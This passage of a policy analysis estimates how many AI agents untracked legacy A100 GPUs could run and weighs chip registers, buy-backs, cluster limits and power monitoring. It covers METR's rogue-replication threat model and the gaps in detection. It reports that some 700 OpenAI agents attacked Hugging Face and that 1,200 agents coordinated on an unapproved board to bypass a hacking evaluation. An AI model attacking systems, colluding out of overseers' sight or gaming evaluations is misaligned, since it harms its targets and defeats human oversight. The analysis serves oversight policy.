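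**H100s sold before tracking.** The 4 million Hopper chips that Huang said NVIDIA had shipped by October 2025 matter far more than either of these. Suppose the A100's shares apply to them, except that all have at least 80 GB. That leaves about 102,000 servers, each generating roughly 1,000 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, for another 4.4 trillion tokens a day. The total would be about eight times the central estimate. This is probably still low, because Hopper chips are younger than A100s and fewer have failed, and an H200 has room for many more sessions.

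Where to draw the line between old and new chips therefore matters more than any input in the ranking except the tokens per worker-equivalent.

### Checking from the top down

The top-down method skips servers, batches and memory:

Tokens per day = rated operations per day × utilization ÷ operations per token

The 184,000 usable A100s can do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day at their 16-bit speed. Kimi K2.6 uses 64 billion weight operations per token, so with Epoch AI's utilization range of 5% to 30%, the estimate is 4 to 23 trillion tokens a day. That is 3 to 20 times the 1.2 trillion from the server calculation, which assumes the fleet is always busy.

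Most of the gap comes from the number of operations assumed per output token. Including the worked example's input and attention raises that number to about 830 billion, 13 times as many. The top-down method then gives 0.3 to 1.8 trillion output tokens a day, a range that includes the 1.2 trillion.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 830 billion comes from the same worked example as the 1.2 trillion. It shows only that the calculated efficiency of 20% falls within a range that Epoch AI based partly on other models. Neither figure includes a load factor. Epoch AI doesn't say whether its utilization range already allows for idle hours, so applying a load factor to a top-down result might count those hours twice.

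A comparison with OpenAI is a little more independent. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day on the 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40 million for each. One of its two methods for estimating the daily total used no hardware data. It multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by an assumed 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. A busy legacy fleet running Kimi K2.6 would generate about 20 million tokens per H100-equivalent per day, half of OpenAI's rate, which is plausible for older chips with long agent contexts.

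Rated speed is a poor guide to capacity across chip generations, though. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the inference capacity of the world's AI chips grew 4.6 times in a year, while their rated 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. Li measures capacity with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the index's test, in which each request has 262,000 tokens in cache and about 1,000 new ones. At that length, an A100 server would have room for only about 15 Kimi K2.6 sessions.

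A GB300 is equivalent to 8 H200s by the index but 41 by the AA-AgentPerf results. The two tests differ in context, speed and tuning, and the GB300 ran Kimi K3 at only about half the speed the index predicted. Since the results for two recent chips differ this much, converting A100s into H100-equivalents and multiplying by someone else's figure for agents per H100 could easily give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of several.

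### Other published counts of AI workers

No published estimate covers the legacy fleet, but several cover how many AI workers or agents other hardware could run. They differ mostly in how they define one worker or agent. The last column of the table shows how many the legacy fleet could run under each definition, based on its central output on Kimi K2.6 of 6.9 million tokens per second after the load factor.

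| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Published result | Legacy fleet, same definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | The tokens for one person's working day | 7 million (0.4–300 million) | 240,000 to 2.5 million |
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs* | The chips that trained GPT-4 | A copy writing 10 tokens per second | 300,000 | 690,000 |
| 01.me, 2026 | Chips used for inference worldwide | A session writing 100 tokens per second | 6.8 million | 69,000 |
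| Li and Bye, 2026 | Chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 | One session that never stops | 33–171 million, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 115,000 at 30 tokens per second |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's chips in late 2027 | A copy thinking at 50 times human speed | 1 million | 10,000 |

The last column ranges from 10,000 to 2.5 million, although every row assumes the same hardware, model and load factor. The figures in the rows at 100 tokens per second and above are only theoretical, because no Kimi K2.6 session on an A100 server would generate tokens that fast.

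Epoch AI's range is wide because it combines two ways of converting tokens into workers. For 19 trillion tokens, converting by human thinking speed gives about 80 million workers, and converting by the METR tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, which it put at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and got about 100,000 workers. The same method gives fewer than 6,000 workers for the legacy fleet. The brain figure measures how much computation a person might need, which has no fixed relation to how much a language model needs for the same task.

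*Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can, its developer could run at first. It divides the available computing power by the computing power one AGI needs. It assumes that the available computing power equals that of the training run, since the developer can reuse the same chips afterwards. The table's 300,000 comes from an earlier estimate that the paper reviews, by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson divided GPT-4's training computation by 115 days to get 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, then divided that by the 10¹³ operations per second that one copy needs to produce 10 tokens per second at 10¹² operations per token.

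Applied to the legacy fleet's rated speed, that formula would give about 90 million copies of Kimi K2.6, roughly 65 times as many as the server calculation gives for the same chips at full load. The two omissions described above explain the whole difference, with input and attention accounting for a factor of 13 and efficiency for a factor of 5. Part of the factor of 5 wouldn't apply to Davidson's own number, which is based on the computation the chips actually achieved in a training run.

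*Counting AGIs* considers older hardware, noting that inference can run on lower-quality chips than training needs and that a developer might rent computing power across several countries. It then sets these options aside because rival firms would compete for the same chips and a government project might exclude outside chips for security reasons. Those objections concern the first company to build an AGI and don't apply to open-weight models.

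01.me's estimate has almost the same structure as the one here. It groups 3.6 million H200-equivalents used for inference into eight-GPU servers that write 3,000 tokens per second each, halves the total for the load factor and divides by 100 tokens per second per digital employee. Two of its assumptions raise the estimate. It counts no compute for input because of caching, and 3,000 tokens per second is more than twice what eight H200s reached on DeepSeek R1 at a much slower 30 tokens per second per user. Another assumption lowers the estimate, because a digital employee who works 40 hours a week takes up a place on a server all week. If the employees worked in shifts, the same servers could support about 28 million of them. 01.me's employee writes 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, which is close to the central worker-equivalent used here.

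Li and Bye estimate how many chips the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory would allow, then multiply by the number of sessions per chip. The 33 to 171 million applies to the most capable commercial models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Li and Bye convert sessions into jobs by hours alone, so one session running day and night counts as 4.2 full-time employees. By that rule, the legacy fleet's 900,000 sessions would count as 3.9 million employees, about 12 times the 330,000 that their tokens would support. Hours are a poor measure of these sessions because each writes only 7.5 tokens per second.

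AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes the opposite case, in which fewer copies each work very fast. It projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 500 words per second each, mostly on specialised inference chips. The legacy fleet could not reach that speed, because an A100 server needs tens of milliseconds to write each token even for a single small batch, and adding servers doesn't shorten that time.

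## What the numbers imply for autonomous deployment risk

The central estimate of about 900,000 slow Kimi K2.6 agents, or 115,000 fast ones, is an upper limit on how many agents untracked A100s could run on average if their owners gave half of each day to agent work. It is not a forecast, and the number of agents running on these chips today could be close to zero. The estimate also doesn't indicate what future agents would do.

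To turn this capacity into a deployment, the operator needs, among other things, an open-weight model that can work alone for long periods. Kimi K2.6 makes errors in its tool calls, so it is unclear how well it would work for days without a person to correct it.

The operator also needs access to the machines. The 23,000 usable servers belong to an unknown number of owners, and many of the servers already do paid work. Anyone who wanted a tenth of them would have to obtain 2,300 servers from many different owners, some of whom would probably tell others about it.

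Power is a much larger obstacle for thousands of servers in one place than for a single server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which an installed A100 draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the server's power. At that rate, one eight-GPU server would draw 8 kilowatts and all 184,000 usable chips would draw about 184 megawatts, about a tenth of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025.

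Finally, the deployment can continue only if nobody stops the agents. Agents that affect the outside world use internet connections, online accounts and payment services, and the companies that provide these can cut the agents off without knowing where the chips are. The hardware estimate doesn't measure how quickly those companies would notice the agents.

### The fleet's share of the world's computing power

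A million A100s have about as much computing power as 0.32 million H100s. That is about 2% of the total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published the data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The total has grown since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, if installation takes three months. The table compares the legacy fleet with those 16 million and with the computing power that individual companies use. The company figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

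| | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Usable untracked A100s and A800s (184,000) | 58,000 | 0.4% |
| All A100s and A800s ever shipped (1.8 million) | 570,000 | 3.6% |
| Colossus 1, one data centre that Anthropic rents from xAI | about 300,000 | 1.9% |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7.4% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |

The usable part of the legacy fleet has about a fifth of the rated speed of Colossus 1. Its share of the world's AI computing power is also falling quickly. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025. That would bring the total sold to about 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the usable A100s would make up about 0.1% of it.

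An A100 server generates about 60% as many Kimi K2.6 tokens as an H100 server. Counting by output instead of rated speed would therefore roughly double the first row, but it would still be below 1%.

### How many chips a known group of agents would need

A small share of the world's computing power can run many agents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days, according to a METR investigation reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, where they tried to work out how to bypass a common hacking evaluation.

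Running 1,200 Kimi K2.6 agents at 7.5 tokens per second each would take 15 A100 servers, or 120 cards. Running them at 30 tokens per second each would take about 120 servers. With 128,000 tokens of context, they would need about 39 servers, which would run more slowly. Even 120 servers are only 0.5% of the usable fleet.

This compares the number of agents, not their abilities. Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as GPT-5, and OpenAI was testing newer models by July 2026, so the same number of Kimi K2.6 agents might not have managed the attack. OpenAI could also stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing, whereas the authorities would first have to find out who was running an untracked server.

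### METR's threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, considered a more extreme case, in which AI agents outside human control obtain computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population reaching a large scale, using 10,000 H100-equivalents as a marker of that scale. The report's authors disagreed about how seriously to take the threat.

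The usable legacy fleet has about six times the rated speed of METR's marker of 10,000 H100s. Matching the marker's speed would take about 32,000 A100s, or 4,000 servers, and matching its output on Kimi K2.6 would take only about 17,000 A100s. The hardware exists, but gathering it would be difficult, because either one operator would have to control that many GPUs or many operators would have to work together.

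METR's scenario also assumes more than the estimate does, because the agents themselves would have to obtain the hardware and keep it running. A person or company could deploy agents on A100s they already own. The July incident shows that agents can coordinate in large numbers without permission, but it is weaker evidence that they could sustain themselves, because they were taking part in an evaluation that OpenAI was running.

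Much of the debate is about what everyone else's AI systems would be doing at the time. Rogue agents with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and they would fall further behind if leading companies kept adding more. A growing population of agents would also become easier to notice. But if governments agreed to slow AI development, agents outside the agreement could make up a larger share of the most capable AI activity, so the same small fleet would matter more.

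### Whether the old fleet matters

One reading of the estimate is that the old fleet keeps a large agent population possible whatever governments do about new chips. An opposing reading is that the old fleet matters little, because anyone who wants agents would do better to rent newer hardware.

One reason to take the old fleet seriously is that its owners need nothing more from NVIDIA. Location-verification rules apply to an A100 only when it is transferred or crosses a border, if they apply at all. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and newer models such as Kimi K2.7 Code can make the same server more useful.

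Hardware failures will not remove this risk soon. If A100s keep failing at about 5% a year, the rate behind the central estimate, more than 80% of today's working cards will still work at the end of 2030.

The best open models are outgrowing older GPUs. Kimi K3, for example, is too big for one A100 server. The fleet may therefore stop being useful for the most demanding work well before the chips wear out. But this doesn't reduce the risk from tasks that today's open models can already do.

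A more serious reply is that controlling the A100s would achieve little while the H100s remain uncontrolled. Adding the Hopper chips already sold raises the estimated token output about eightfold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s would have a higher total rated speed than all the usable A100s.

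The argument that the old fleet is marginal rests on speed, cost and ease of access. The speed argument is strong, since an A100 server can run only about ten Kimi K2.6 sessions at 30 tokens per second. Work that needs quick responses will go to newer chips if the operator can get them.

The cost argument depends on whether the operator rents or owns the GPUs. DeepSeek valued its H800s at $2 per GPU-hour in 2025. At that price, an eight-GPU H100 server writing 1,000 tokens per second would produce a million Kimi K2.6 output tokens for about $4.40. A rented A100 server would match this only if each card rented for $1.20 an hour or less. Racks of the newest chips should cost even less per token for an operator with enough work to fill them.

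Someone who already owns the A100s mainly pays for electricity. At 8 kilowatts per server and an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, generating a million output tokens would take about 37 cents of electricity, before cooling. An H100 server would use nearly as much for the same output, if each of its cards takes 1,500 watts as in Epoch AI's example. So although the old chips are expensive to rent for this work, an owner can keep running them cheaply.

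It is also unclear whether older GPUs are easier to get access to than newer ones. Newer chips can be rented, and many are owned outside the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29% would be about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, a hundred times the usable legacy fleet. However, much of it belongs to well-known companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, and a company that rents out chips can close a customer's account.

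Rented chips have also become harder to get. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% in 2026, and suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were the likely cause. An operator who can't compete with them for new hardware has more reason to use old cards.

The importance of the old A100 fleet depends on how well governments control newer chips. While newer chips are easy to rent, the old fleet adds little to what a determined operator could do. If governments managed to control them, the A100s would become one of the main sources of computing power left outside those controls.

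### Registering chips already sold

Scher and colleagues describe in detail how governments could find chips that companies have already sold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would halt the development of such systems. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

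Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster above a size limit and move it into declared, monitored facilities. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, along with serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, so the register would not by itself stop anyone from running agents.

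Governments would check owners' reports against sales records from NVIDIA and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The draft suggests using records from the previous few years, but most A100s shipped before late 2022. Sales records would also miss later resales. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring repair shops and informal resellers, and this monitoring would matter more for five-year-old cards than for new ones.

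Scher and colleagues' rule for broken chips would also suit an old fleet. A failed chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise repair it and return it to service. Firmware that reports a chip's location would help less, because, as Scher and colleagues note, existing chips don't have it and owners could refuse to install it.

A register that covers only new chips leaves a gap if the old fleet matters, and tracing old sales becomes harder every year. If the old fleet is marginal, registration should start with H100s and newer chips, which have far more computing power and more recent sales records. A government could cover both cases with a single register, adding the newest chips first and requiring A100 owners to report before the next round of resales.

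### Buying chips back

Scher and colleagues also suggest paying owners. A government could buy the chips and put them in a monitored facility, or owners could keep ownership of chips housed there and use them remotely, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments could buy broken cards more cheaply and destroy them. In the United States, the government could also take chips without the owner's consent if it paid fair compensation.

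Buying the chips would cost a government a modest amount by the standards of AI spending. At $3,000 per card, about a quarter of the average original price, the 184,000 usable untracked chips would cost about $550 million. But nobody knows which chips those are, so the offer would have to be open to the whole installed base of about 1.2 million, and buying all of them would cost about $3.7 billion. For comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre.

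The programme would mostly attract idle or failing cards, because an owner with steady work for the cards would have little reason to accept $3,000. At Kimi K2.6's list prices, the tokens from a half-busy A100 server are worth about $310 a day, or roughly $14,000 per card per year, though few owners could sell all their tokens at that price. The programme would still keep the cards it bought from reaching a new owner, but it would remove less capacity than the number of cards suggests.

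A buy-back makes sense mainly if governments have already restricted newer chips. Without those restrictions, an operator could sell A100s to the government and spend the money on renting better chips.

### Limits on cluster size

The draft agreement originally applied to any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of rated speed. Chips count toward a cluster if they are in one place, are joined by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together over any network. Scher and colleagues chose this limit with training in mind. They calculated that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans training.

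They also wanted a limit that hobbyists would not cross by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They expect inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

The speed limit allows 50 A100s, enough for six servers and about 480 Kimi K2.6 sessions. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026, which a cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory would exceed. For 80 GB A100s, this lowers the maximum from 50 cards to 16, or from six servers to two.

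MIRI changed its registration limit because someone could have secretly trained a large model across many small groups of chips. Its simulations suggest that the new limit would force such an operation to use five times as many groups and nearly double its cost. The new limit also happens to be a better measure for agents, because memory determines how many Kimi K2.6 sessions an A100 server can hold. Someone could still run about 160 sessions on two A100 servers without registering them.

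A size limit cannot remove the capacity of scattered servers. If every usable server stood alone, all 23,000 would fall below the limit and could still run an average of about 900,000 sessions at half load. The limit does make it harder for one operator to collect many servers in one place. The 15 servers needed for 1,200 slow agents would exceed it. However, they have only about 38 H100-equivalents of speed, which is well inside the range that Scher and colleagues consider difficult to find.

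The draft's training limits would also affect agents. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the proposed maximum, so developers could no longer train a model on that scale. Owners of old chips could keep using the models they already had, but those models would improve more slowly or not at all. Slowing the release of better open-weight models may do as much to reduce the risk from the legacy fleet as finding the chips.

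### Watching large power users

Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually occupy large sites, and satellites can often detect their substations and heat. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit places with unusually high electricity use, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has secretly converted them into data centres.

For the same rated speed, older chips are easier to detect this way because they draw more power. In Epoch AI's example, an A100 uses two thirds as much power as an H100 but has less than a third of its speed. A site with enough A100s to match 10,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, compared with 15 megawatts for the H100s.

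Few such sites are likely to exist, because each would need 32,000 A100s and Air Street Press's index lists only 41,208 across all the clusters it knows of. Sixteen A100s draw about 16 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. Monitoring power use could therefore expose an operator with thousands of old cards, but it would miss the scattered owners who make the fleet hard to track. It works much better for finding large undeclared sites full of newer chips.

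### Which decisions depend on the uncertainty

The estimate is wide, but several answers stay the same across the whole range. The low and high columns below assume that every relevant input is wrong in the same direction, which is very unlikely.

| Question | All inputs low | Central | All inputs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the fleet run 1,200 Kimi K2.6 agents? | Yes, about 11,000 | Yes, about 900,000 | Yes, many millions |
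| Does its rated speed reach METR's marker of 10,000 H100-equivalents? | No, 5,700 | Yes, 58,000 | Yes, 370,000 |
| Does it exceed that of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers Epoch AI tracks? | No | No | No |
| What would buying the installed base cost at $3,000 per card? | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $8.3 billion |

Governments therefore can't rely on controlling new chips to prevent incidents involving a thousand or so agents, even if the low estimate is right. If they are worried only about rivals to the leading AI companies, they can largely ignore the A100s, even at the high estimate.

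The conclusion that newer chips should be registered first is also fairly safe. Even with 145,000 usable A100 servers, the highest value in the estimate, the old fleet would generate fewer Kimi K2.6 tokens than the central estimate for H100s and H200s.

The uncertainty does matter for a buy-back, because the budget depends on how many cards still work and what their owners would accept. It also matters for deciding how many inspectors to hire, since the untracked share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. A register would be worth its cost partly because it would reduce this uncertainty. If the large cloud companies had to report their A100s, a government would know how many remain unaccounted for before it spent money on finding or buying them.

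The number of tokens per worker-equivalent matters for estimating how much fraud or hacking the agents could carry out, but it does not affect a cluster-size limit or the cost of a register.
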